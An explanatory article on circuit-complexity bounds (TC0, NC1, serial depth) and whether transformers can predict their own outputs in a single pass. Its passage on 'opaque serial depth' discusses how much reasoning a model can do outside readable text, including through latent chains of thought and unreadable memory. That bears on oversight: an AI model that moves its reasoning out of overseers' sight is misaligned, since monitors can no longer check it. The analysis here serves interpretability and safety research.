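# Circuit complexity limits on whether a neural network can predict its own outputs

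## What would it mean for a neural network to predict its own output?

Self-prediction means that a neural network states what its output on a given input would be, or some property of that output, without first writing the output out. People ask language models, which are neural networks that continue a text, to do this when they ask what a model would answer, whether it would refuse, or how it would act in some situation. Suppose a model continues "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a new conversation, someone quotes the same opening to the same model and asks only for the second letter of the continuation. The correct reply is "i", and the model has to give it without first writing "Kingdom". The example comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models questions such as "What would have been the second character in your response to P?"

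Whether a model predicts its own output correctly depends partly on what it has learned and partly on how much computation it can do before it replies. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures the computation a problem requires by the size and depth of the circuits that solve it. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, are limited mainly in depth.

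### From one pass to a finished answer

Before a transformer processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position, then passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from itself and earlier positions, weighting some more than others. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

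A single pass is one run of the network from input to next-token distribution, with no written intermediate steps. The network can process all positions within a layer at the same time, but each layer depends on the output of the one below it. A longer input therefore makes the pass wider but not deeper.

To produce more than one token, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the network produces a special end marker. In their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) call such a model autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. Each generated token allows another pass, which can build on the tokens from earlier passes. A chain of thought, meaning tokens that a model writes before its answer and then reads back, therefore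 adds sequential steps.

Let x be the input and f(x) the most probable next token after a single pass. Generation then produces y1 = f(x), y2 = f(x, y1), y3 = f(x, y1, y2) and so on. Let T be the number of generated tokens and G(x) the final answer, which for simplicity we take to be the last token, yT. If the model answers at once, T is 1 and G(x) is f(x). If it reasons in writing first, T may be in the thousands. Let g be any function that maps an output to one of its properties, such as its second letter, whether it is an odd number, or whether it favours the riskier of two options.

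In the opening example, the right reply is g(f(x)), provided that "Kingdom" is a single token. If the vocabulary splits the word into "K" and "ingdom", the second letter is in the second token, so the question is about the result of two passes.

### Five tasks

"Predicting one's own output" can mean at least five things, and they make very different demands on computation.

1. Answering. The input is x and the output is f(x). No prediction takes place, since the pass itself produces the answer. Binder and colleagues avoided asking models to repeat their exact output for this reason: a model could ignore the words "what would your output be" and simply respond to the prompt that follows them.
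2. Giving a property in one pass. The input is a question that quotes x and asks for g; call it q(x). The model succeeds if f(q(x)) = g(f(x)). The same network, with the same weights and the same number of layers, stands on both sides of the equation.
3. Foreseeing the end in one pass. The model has to give G(x), or g(G(x)), immediately, although it would ordinarily reach G(x) only after T tokens. A model that would fill two pages with working before it wrote "yes" or "no" has to give the verdict now.
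4. Predicting after a chain of thought. The target is again G(x), but the model may write before it commits itself. It could, for instance, write out the very working that it would have produced for x.
5. Predicting an output that the prediction can change. Here the prediction p enters the text on which the output depends, so the target is G(x, p) and a correct prediction has to satisfy p = G(x, p). A model that announces which of two options it will pick, and then picks with the announcement in front of it, is in this position.

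The last of these tasks can have no correct answer. If the model is told to name one of two options and then pick the other, and it does so, its prediction is wrong however many layers the network has. In the other tasks a correct answer always exists (leaving aside ties and endless generation), and the only question is whether the model can compute it.

All five definitions concern only the model's reply, not how the model arrives at it. One natural method is to compute the output internally and then read off the property, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. But a model may also reach the right reply by a shortcut. If nearly all of its answers to a certain kind of question begin with "The", it can guess that the second letter is "h" without computing the answer, and it will usually be right. A limit on self-simulation therefore doesn't necessarily limit self-prediction.

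### Circuits, and what depth measures

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple components, called gates, that operate on zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Signals travel from the inputs to an output without loops. To find the circuit's size, we count its inputs and gates together. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. The lecture notes *Lecture 12* equate depth with parallel time and the number of gates with total work, the time a machine would need to evaluate the gates one by one.

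Circuits of the same size can have different depths. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven two-input AND gates. The gates can be wired in a row, each adding one more bit to the result so far, for a depth of seven. Or they can combine the bits in pairs, then keep pairing the results until one remains, for a depth of three. The second design finishes sooner because some of its gates work at the same time. Circuit complexity covers how far such rearrangement can reduce depth, and which problems require some steps in sequence however the gates are arranged.

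A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Theorists then ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually also require uniformity, which means that a very simple procedure can construct the circuit for any given n. Strobl and colleagues point out that without uniformity, tiny circuits of constant depth can solve even some problems that no computer program can solve, because an answer that depends only on the input's length can be hard-wired into the circuit for that length.

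Every real model has a maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues defend studying unbounded lengths because the maximum keeps rising, and because fixing it would make every problem finite and erase many of the distinctions between classes. A class therefore describes how the resources a problem needs grow with input length n. Knowing that a problem needs depth proportional to the logarithm of n is not enough to determine the length at which a particular network will fail. For example, the binary logarithm of a million is about 20, and a network with a few dozen layers already has more layers than that.

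Three classes matter most for what follows. The digits in the names of the first two are exponents. Circuits for the classes NCk and TCk may have depth proportional to the k-th power of log n, according to the background section of *LED* (2026), a paper on another family of language models. An exponent of 0 gives constant depth, and an exponent of 1 gives depth proportional to log n.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates may take majority votes over any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this as making counting possible within a single layer of the circuit. For example, one majority gate can decide whether a motion has passed, however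 many people vote. Sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers are also in TC0, although both look sequential when a person does them on paper.

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. One example is deciding whether five cups in a row end up in their original order after a list of n rearrangements. Following the moves one by one takes n steps. But any two successive rearrangements combine into one, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reduce a thousand rearrangements to one in ten rounds. Nobody knows how to do this in a number of rounds that stays constant as the list grows. The problem is complete for NC1, which means that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. A constant-depth solution would therefore place all of NC1 in TC0.

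P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. One example is deciding whether an applicant is eligible for a benefit, given some facts about the applicant and a thousand rules of the form "if A and B hold, then C holds". Each conclusion may trigger another rule, so the chain of deductions can be nearly as long as the list of rules. A computer can follow the chain easily, but no one has found a general way to shorten it to logarithmic depth. *Lecture 12* lists the formal version of this problem, Horn-SAT, as complete for P.

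Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. To show that TC0 lies inside NC1, we replace each majority gate with a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates. The circuit adds up the gate's n input bits in a tree with log n levels and compares the total with n/2. In ordinary binary, the partial sums get longer towards the top of the tree, and passing carries through them adds depth at every level. *Lecture 12* avoids this by writing numbers in base two with the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that 37 can be written as 3213 or 3221. This flexibility lets each carry depend on only two neighbouring columns, so each addition takes constant depth and the whole tree has logarithmic depth.

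Strobl and colleagues describe it as widely believed, but not proved, that NC1 is larger than TC0. The run of AI-generated proofs in 2026 has not obviously brought a proof closer. In November Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of an algebraic analogue of the statement that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the blog post Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far, but judged that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. An argument about depth that starts from "if TC0 is not equal to NC1" therefore rests on an unproved assumption, though one that most specialists would accept.

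### Every input, or most inputs

A problem belongs to one of these classes only if some circuit family in the class gives the right answer on every input of every length. Proving that a problem lies outside the class shows that every such family gets at least one input wrong, but not that it is wrong often. This is a worst-case claim, which can be very different from a claim about typical inputs. Suppose the five cups are rearranged at random, so that all 120 final orders are equally likely. A circuit that always answers "no, they are not back in order" computes nothing, yet it is right 119 times out of 120. If the question is instead which cup has ended up on the left, a constant answer is right only one time in five. How much a worst-case limit matters in practice depends on the question and on the inputs that actually occur.

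In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow makes the same point about harder problems. Nobody knows how to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another much faster than by trying every group of 300. Even if P differs from NP, meaning no efficient method solves every case of such problems, existing solvers and neural networks might still do well on the cases people care about.

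A worst-case theorem about self-prediction can hold even if a model predicts its own answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. Poor predictions do not confirm the theorem either, because the model may have had enough depth but never learned the skill. Strobl and colleagues draw this distinction between what a network can express and what training will find. Logic alone can show that no network can do a task for every input, as with the instruction to pick the option that the network did not name. Showing that networks of a certain depth cannot do a task requires circuit complexity and usually an unproved assumption, while showing that present models do not do it requires experiments.

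So far f(x) has been the single most probable token, which makes the output deterministic. In ordinary use, software often draws the token at random from the network's distribution instead. This is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws with exactly the probabilities the network computed. When the output is random, the sensible target for prediction is the distribution. If a model would answer "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, no prediction of a single answer can be right more than half the time. Binder and colleagues used both targets, the output at temperature 0 and the distribution of outputs at temperature 1.

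When a model predicts a property of its own output, the property of its most probable answer can differ from the most probable property across all its answers. Suppose a model would answer "Paris" with probability 0.40, "London" with 0.35 and "Rome" with 0.25. The most probable answer is "Paris", whose second letter is "a". But the most probable second letter is "o", with probability 0.60, because "London" and "Rome" share it. Anyone scoring the model's self-prediction has to decide beforehand which letter counts as correct.

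Sampling makes prediction harder when the answer follows a chain of thought, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every text that the model might have written before it, each weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and T = 10, there are about 2 × 10^42 such texts. Running the model once takes ten passes and yields one draw from the distribution. Many runs give an estimate, but there are generally too many texts to compute the exact probability by enumeration. Treating the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input makes the target deterministic, so that G(x) is again a single answer, but a model asked to predict itself in ordinary use does not have those numbers.

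## Why is one pass through a transformer a shallow computation?

A longer input gives a transformer more work in each layer but no extra layers. For a single pass to be shallow in the sense of circuit complexity, each layer must also avoid long sequential computations, even when attention at one position has to add up contributions from a million others. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this holds for transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision, which means that the number of bits in each internal value is proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute everything that such a transformer computes in a single pass, so its next-token function f(x) lies in TC0.

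### Turning layers into gates

The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit piece by piece. The circuit uses threshold gates, which check whether at least k (or at most k) of their inputs are 1, for any chosen k. A majority gate is a threshold gate where k is half the number of inputs.

A circuit can compute most parts of a transformer with lookup tables. Each position's vector has a fixed number of components, so under log precision it fits into c log n bits for some constant c. That is enough to store a location in the text, since 20 bits can number a million tokens, but not enough to store the text itself. A string of c log n bits can take only n^c different values, so the circuit can have a separate gate for each one. The first level of the circuit has NOT gates that invert the input bits. The second has an AND gate for each possible string, which outputs 1 only for that string.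 The third has an OR gate for each output bit, connected to the strings for which that bit should be 1. This circuit has depth 3 and roughly n^c gates for any function, so multiplication needs no more depth than comparison. If the vectors had n bits instead, the table would need 2^n rows, which grows faster than any polynomial.

Sums over all positions are too big for a table, so we compute them with threshold gates. To add n short numbers, we can write them under one another in binary and count the 1s in every column at once. Each column has one gate that tests for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on. This leaves one partial total per column, and a constant number of further levels can combine these totals. An exact total may need more bits than the format allows, so Merrill and Sabharwal define addition to discard very small terms, as computer hardware does. Let a be the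 depth of the addition circuit, which does not depend on n.

Now let hj be the vector at position j, and let s(i, j) be the score that position i gives to position j. Attention computes, for each position i,

Σj (s(i, j) / Zi) · hj, where Zi = Σj s(i, j).

Dividing by Zi makes the weights add up to 1. In ordinary transformers the scores contain an exponential, and the whole operation is known as softmax attention. A circuit for one layer works through the formula from the inside out:

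1. Lookup tables compute all the scores s(i, j) in parallel, at depth 3.
2. Addition circuits compute the totals Zi, at depth a.
3. Lookup tables divide each score by its total and multiply the result by hj, at depth 3.
4. Addition circuits sum these products, at depth a.
5. A lookup table applies the feed-forward network at each position, at depth 3.

A layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a. Another table of depth 3 first turns the tokens into vectors, so a network with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. If a were 6, for example, a 40-layer network would have depth 843 whether the input had a hundred tokens or a million, because the input length affects only the number of gates.

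So far the argument shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n. Uniformity also requires a simple way to produce it. Merrill and Sabharwal require a program that takes only the length n and prints the circuit, using memory proportional to log n. That is enough memory to hold a few counters but not the whole circuit. Their program loops over layers and positions. It pads all circuits of the same kind to equal size, so it can calculate from its counters where each wire should go. It computes each row of a lookup table when needed, which is possible because the functions inside a transformer need little memory.

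The theorem covers only a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that it extends from yes-or-no answers to next-word prediction, which is a choice from a fixed vocabulary, but not to a model that reads back its own earlier output. So it applies to f(x) but not to an answer G(x) that comes after a chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to hardware's ability to process all positions at the same time, which made transformers practical to train at large scale. They speculate that any design equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

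### Does the limit come from rounding?

The log-precision assumption lets the number of bits grow with the input. Real hardware does not add bits this way, and an idealized transformer does not round at all. Log precision keeps the lookup tables small, so the conclusion that one pass is shallow might depend entirely on this assumption.

A theory that fixes the number of bits per number while the input grows without limit is a poor model of transformers in practice. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) considers a position that attends equally to n others, giving each a weight of 1/n. Once 1/n falls well below the smallest number in the format, every weight rounds to zero and the head attends to nothing. With 8-bit numbers this could happen at about 2,000 tokens, but with ordinary 16-bit numbers it happens only at about a hundred million, and with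 bfloat16, another common format, at about 10^42. Models in ordinary use can therefore spread their attention over their whole input, which a fixed-precision theory would rule out.

The same paper tightened the upper bound. For every log-precision transformer, a single sentence of first-order logic with majority gives the same yes-or-no answer as the transformer on every input, whatever its length. Such a sentence can use "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions", as in "for at least half of the positions i, token i is a b". Using one finite sentence for all lengths is a stricter form of uniformity than using a program that prints a circuit for each length.

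Merrill and Sabharwal used this to prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. This means that, given a list of which of n workers can do which of n jobs, they cannot always count the ways to give every worker a different suitable job. The result is not very informative about depth, because nobody knows an efficient way to do this count on an ordinary computer either.

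*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a transformer stays in TC0 even if its bits of precision grow as any polynomial in n. Lookup tables no longer work at that size, so the proof uses arithmetic circuits. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide long numbers, and can multiply n of them together. To compute an exponential, the circuit adds up enough terms of its Taylor series, a sum of powers that approaches the true value, and it can compute all the terms at once. Chiang also treated a simplified transformer in which each position divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions. This kind needs no rounding, because each layer multiplies the number of bits by at most about n, so the total stays polynomial over a fixed number of layers. For softmax attention with exact real numbers, the result still requires that the final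 score never come too close to the boundary between yes and no, although the permitted margin is extremely small.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) varies precision, vector width, attention type and depth together. With a constant number of bits per number, transformers of fixed depth cannot count without limit, so they stay within AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that have AND, OR and NOT gates but no majority gates. With logarithmic precision the bound is TC0, and raising the precision further adds nothing. Widening the vectors or changing the type of attention doesn't help either. Models with enough padding tokens, which are meaningless extra tokens that provide more parallel work space, can compute everything in these classes. For ordinary models the classes are upper bounds, and Svete and colleagues conjecture that a model without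 padding cannot reach all of TC0. Extra depth does enlarge the class, for instance when a model repeats its layers more often on longer inputs.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers remains a constant-depth circuit even when it computes with far more precision than any hardware offers, so the limit does not come from rounding.

### Are TC0, NC1 and P different classes?

An upper bound of TC0 rules out a problem only if the problem lies outside TC0. The problems of most interest here are only conjectured to lie outside it. As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have separated TC0 from NC1 or from P.

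The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is stronger than the conjecture that TC0 differs from P. P contains NC1, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from P, but TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can track five shuffled cups through every list of moves in a single pass needs the stronger conjecture. So does the same claim about another NC1-complete problem that Chiang mentions, working out whether a formula such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)" is true. The claim about Horn-SAT, the problem with the thousand eligibility rules, needs only the weaker one.

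Any claim that a problem in this field is open now needs a date. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and neither separation appears in their titles. In November OpenAI proved a lower bound on the work needed to check that all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) used the proof checker Lean to connect that bound to ordinary circuits with two-input gates, whose size has to grow faster than the list. But a shallow circuit can solve this problem by comparing all pairs of items at the same time, so the problem is in TC0, and no lower bound on circuit size for it can separate TC0 from a larger class.

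Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether TC0 equals P.

Experts have recently been wrong about such questions. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had put the probability that P differs from NP at 97 per cent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, it fell to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles, and rose to 96 after the November proof of the algebraic analogue of P differing from NP. The caveat "unless TC0 equals NC1" (or P) therefore matters slightly more than it did a year ago.

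### A model of fixed size

A more basic objection would stand even if someone proved that the classes differ. A deployed model has one set of weights and a maximum input length, say a million tokens, so it computes a single finite function. Every finite function is in TC0, because a circuit can list its values. The cup problem is also in TC0 if we limit it to a million moves. So a theorem about ever longer inputs cannot, strictly speaking, establish any limit on what this model can compute.

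The theorem is also of little use as a rough guide to shorter inputs, where "constant" and "logarithmic" depth are hard to tell apart. The constants in the original proof are enormous. Suppose a model stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each at every position. Each position's vector then has 65,536 bits, and a lookup table for a function of one vector needs 2^65,536 rows. If the input length n is about a million, the number of rows is n raised to a power of more than 3,000. That counts as polynomial growth, but nobody could build the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results do not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when n is relatively small.

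I think the objection shows that we can't apply the theorem directly to a particular model. But a particular model can still have a depth limit, because we can count how many of its operations must run one after another.

### Counting the steps of an actual network

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how much sequential reasoning a language model can do without writing any of it down. It uses the depth of a circuit rather than the number of layers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer and some layers involve more sequential work than others.

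Their circuits carry numbers rather than single bits. A gate can either combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. Every gate counts as one step, assuming all numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a neural network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables.

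Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between points marked as interpretable, meaning that a person can read and understand what is there. In an ordinary transformer, these points are the input tokens and each token the model writes. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the count restarts at every token, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass on the longest possible input.

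Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit they can write down. Their algorithm starts from an interpretable output and traces its inputs backwards until it reaches another interpretable point. At each operation, it adds the depth of that operation to the largest total among the inputs. An operation that combines m numbers, such as a long sum, has a depth of log2 m, rounded up.

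They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step, since the multiplications happen in parallel), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
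- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9, for a network that most people would describe as having three layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the number in each model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions.

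| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. Doubling it adds 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest, and even at maximum length the terms that depend on T make up less than 3 per cent of the largest model's total. These terms are consistent with the constant depth in the TC0 theorem, because this count limits the number of inputs to each gate and the theorem does not.

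### How much the bounds rule out

All four figures are upper bounds, and the true depths may be much lower, because a more efficient circuit could compute the same function in fewer steps. The figures also depend on how the circuit is written down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built an automatic calculator whose figures for the same four models are 27 to 29 per cent higher than the ones they calculated by hand, partly because software often adds a constant to a sum as a separate step when the constant could be included in the sum at no extra depth. A network with room for 11,662 steps may also have learned to use only a small part of them for any given question.

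The bound is a weak limit on what the model can do. It excludes a task for the 27B model only if every circuit of acceptable size for that task needs more than 11,662 steps, and complexity theorists can seldom prove such lower bounds for concrete tasks. Tracking the shuffled cups takes far fewer steps, since twenty rounds of combining moves in pairs are enough for a million moves. Part of the finite-size objection also applies to the condition on circuit size. "Polynomial in the number of parameters" restricts a growing family of networks, but for a single network, any finite circuit size is below some polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see a related difficulty and suggest that for practical decisions it may be wise to consider only circuits that experts judge to be natural. These problems don't affect the upper bounds, because those come from particular circuits of reasonable size.

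The measure is more useful for comparing designs. A larger model need not be a deeper one, for example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. With 91 billion parameters it came to 4,096 steps, against 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B by the same method. (The comparison is not quite even, because they set the length of the text to only 512 tokens for the larger model, but length contributes little.)

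The differences are much larger when information can pass from token to token without becoming text. Let L be the number of layers and D the number of components in each vector. Ignoring constant factors, the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer is at most L(log T + log D). A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can also run from token to token through the whole text, and the bound becomes (L + T) log D. Models that reason in a latent chain of thought feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If nobody can read those vectors, K such steps multiply the transformer's bound by K.

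For 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 components and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formulas give circuit depths of about 1,700 for the transformer, 1.6 million for the recurrent network, and 1.7 million for a transformer that takes a thousand latent steps. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates and, like the Gemma figures, they are upper bounds. Some recurrent networks have much shallower circuits, because their updates can be combined in pairs just as the cup moves can. If Merrill and Sabharwal are right about the parallelism tradeoff, those networks should be the ones that are easy to train in parallel.

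If a model has a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next and that nobody can read, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D, because each entry may build on earlier ones indefinitely. The depth therefore depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer tests for this but no formal definition. If people learned to translate latent vectors into words reliably, the depth count would restart at each vector, and the thousand-step model would again have the depth of a single pass.

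## Can a network compute, in one pass, a property of what it would answer?

The TC0 limit does not prevent a network from answering "What would be the second letter of your reply?" in a single pass. A constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the reply f(x). Finding the reply's second letter, g(f(x)), then takes only a lookup table from tokens to letters, so g has a constant-depth circuit too. Feeding the output of the first circuit into the second gives a circuit for g(f(x)). Its depth and size are the sums of those of the two circuits, so the depth is still constant and the size is still polynomial. The network receives the question q(x) instead of x, but a shallow circuit can also extract the quoted prompt x from the question. The same argument covers every other property in TC0, such as whether the reply is an odd number.

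This shows only that a suitable circuit exists. The network has a fixed number of layers, and computing f may already take all of them.

### Questions about answers to questions

One kind of self-prediction is outside TC0, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. It involves questions about the model's answers to other questions about its answers, nested to any depth. For example, suppose the innermost prompt is "Reply with 3" and the model obeys. The next question quotes that prompt and asks, "A cup is in the position you would name. Where does it end up if the cups in positions 1 and 3 swap places?" The correct answer is 1. Another question can then quote this one and add another rearrangement.

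Let σ be a rearrangement of five positions, and let qσ(x) be the question that quotes x and asks about σ. A model that predicts itself correctly on every prompt has to satisfy

f(qσ(x)) = σ(f(x))

for every x whose answer is a position, including an x that is itself a question of this kind. With n questions inside one another, the right answer is the position of one cup after n rearrangements. Five such answers, one for each starting position, reveal whether all the cups are back in their original order, and that problem is complete for NC1. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can be right about itself on all of these questions. This holds for every method of prediction, shortcuts included.

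The composition argument still holds, because it applies to any fixed number of levels. Each level adds the constant depth of one more g, so the total depth stays constant unless the number of levels can grow without limit. The result matters little in practice, because nobody asks a model questions nested a thousand deep, and even those would need only ten rounds of combining rearrangements in pairs.

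### A fixed budget of layers

For ordinary questions, the obstacle is the number of layers. A copy of the network with a few layers added at the end could answer them, since the original layers would compute f(x) and the new ones would compute g. The network itself has to compute both with the layers it already has.

Suppose the text begins with the quoted prompt and the question follows. Positions cannot read later text, so the vectors over the quoted prompt are exactly those of an ordinary pass on x. On its way to answering the question, the network therefore does compute f(x), over the last token of the quotation. But the result appears at the top layer, and attention in each layer reads only what the layer below has produced. No later position can read a top-layer vector during the same pass. It can use the answer only if the answer is already recognizable further down. (If instructions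 come before the quotation, the vectors over it will differ somewhat, and the network has to reproduce its ordinary computation in a changed context.)

We say an answer settles at layer k if the network's final readout gives the token the model will choose when applied to the vector at layer k or any later layer. Suppose a model has 40 layers and needs one layer to carry a settled answer to the final position, then three more to find the answer's second letter and prepare it as the reply.

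- For "The capital of France is", the answer settles at layer 25. The extra work occupies layers 26 to 29, which leaves 11 layers to spare.
- For a riddle with several clues, the answer settles at layer 38. The extra work would occupy layers 39 to 42, and the model has no layers 41 and 42.

With this method, the model can give the second letter of its answer to the first prompt but not to the riddle, even though it answers both correctly when they stand alone.

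The settling layer is not a strict limit, however. A property of the answer may settle before the answer does. For instance, the model may have determined by layer 30 that the answer is a French city, but not which one. Layer 30 is then enough to predict the country. Training might also move the whole computation to lower layers, because a network that uses 38 layers to solve a riddle may not need that many.

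The number of extra layers needed to compute g also depends on what a layer can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that the feed-forward network at each position can compute any function of that position's vector that needs little memory. Under this assumption, looking up a property of a single token needs no extra layer, since the last feed-forward network could choose the token and find its second letter in one step. Real feed-forward networks are much more limited, usually to one hidden layer of fixed width, so they may need several layers to do the same. The theorem does not establish how many, since that depends on the particular network.

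### What one more layer can buy

For some tasks, one extra layer provably makes a large difference. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied chains of L look-ups. The text contains L tables, followed by a starting value and a query. The network first looks up the starting value in the last table. It then looks up the result, together with one item from the query, in the preceding table, and repeats this step until it reaches the first table, which is the longest.

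Let H be the number of attention heads, which are attention operations running side by side in one layer. Let d be the number of vector components each head handles, and p the number of bits per component. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot complete the chain on every input of length n if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With L + 1 layers, a transformer can perform the task with a constant number of heads, while d and p grow only as powers of log n. The proof that L layers are too few does not depend on any conjecture about TC0. It models the transformer as a line of players who each hold one part of the text and exchange short messages in L rounds. Players can get information only from those who hold earlier text, who answer each request without remembering it. Because the query comes last, the players with the tables cannot do useful work in advance, and L rounds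 are one too few.

This result depends on the order of the text. An encoder, a transformer in which each position can also read later ones, needs only about log L layers for the same task.

The theorem's bound is far too weak to constrain real models. For two layers, the right-hand side is n^(1/256), which is about 1.06 for a million tokens. A small two-layer transformer with 8 heads, 64 components per head and 16 bits per component has H · d · p = 8,192, so the theorem would apply to it only for texts longer than about 10^1,000 tokens. For 40 layers, the exponent is 1/2^160, and the bound rules out no model that anyone could build.

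Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved a depth hierarchy for transformers with more realistic numerical precision. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count symbols, compare the counts, and then count the positions where a comparison holds. A program's depth is how many levels deep these counts nest. They showed that programs of depth k recognize the same patterns as k-layer transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. They also proved that each extra level of depth makes new patterns recognizable.

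The test task is to decide whether a string consists of exactly m alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For example, "aabbba" has three blocks. A transformer with k layers can do this for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3.

A string can be drawn as a path on a grid that moves one step right for each a and one step up for each b. A comparison of two counts, such as "at most twice as many a's as b's so far", is true on one side of a straight line across the grid and false on the other. A program makes a fixed number of these comparisons, so a large enough grid contains a rectangle that none of the lines crosses. Inside that rectangle, every innermost comparison has a constant result. Yang and colleagues fix the start and end of the string so that the undecided part of the path lies within such a rectangle, which removes one level of counting from the program. They repeat this until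 one level is left. A program with one level essentially cannot detect the order of the symbols, but the task still depends on that order, so the program fails.

They also trained transformers of one to ten layers on the task. With five blocks, accuracy was 11 per cent for one layer, 51 per cent for two and 100 per cent for three, the depth the theory predicts. With ten blocks, it rose from 77 per cent at seven layers to 96 per cent at the predicted eight. In theory, ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the trained model reached only 62 per cent, so a network may fail to learn something its depth allows.

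Both hierarchies establish that for every depth, some task requires one more layer, but neither proves that a particular trained model will fail at self-prediction. Proving that would require showing that g(f(x)), for that model's own f, is such a task. It need not be, even if f is difficult to compute. For example, if a model always answers "yes" or "no" after an elaborate calculation, and g tests whether the answer has fewer than four letters, then g(f(x)) is always true.

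### Does depth form a hierarchy inside TC0?

The two hierarchies concern narrow or otherwise restricted transformers. Nobody has proved a hierarchy for TC0 as a whole, where circuit size can be any polynomial.

Sipser proved in 1983 that, for every depth d, polynomial-size AC0 circuits, which lack majority gates, can compute some functions at depth d that they cannot compute at depth d − 1. *Restrictions of Infinite Circuits* (2026) uses this result. A corresponding result for threshold circuits was still "a central goal" in August 2026, according to *Every Layer Counts* (2026). That paper proves an exponential depth hierarchy for ReLU networks, but this has no immediate consequences for threshold circuits.

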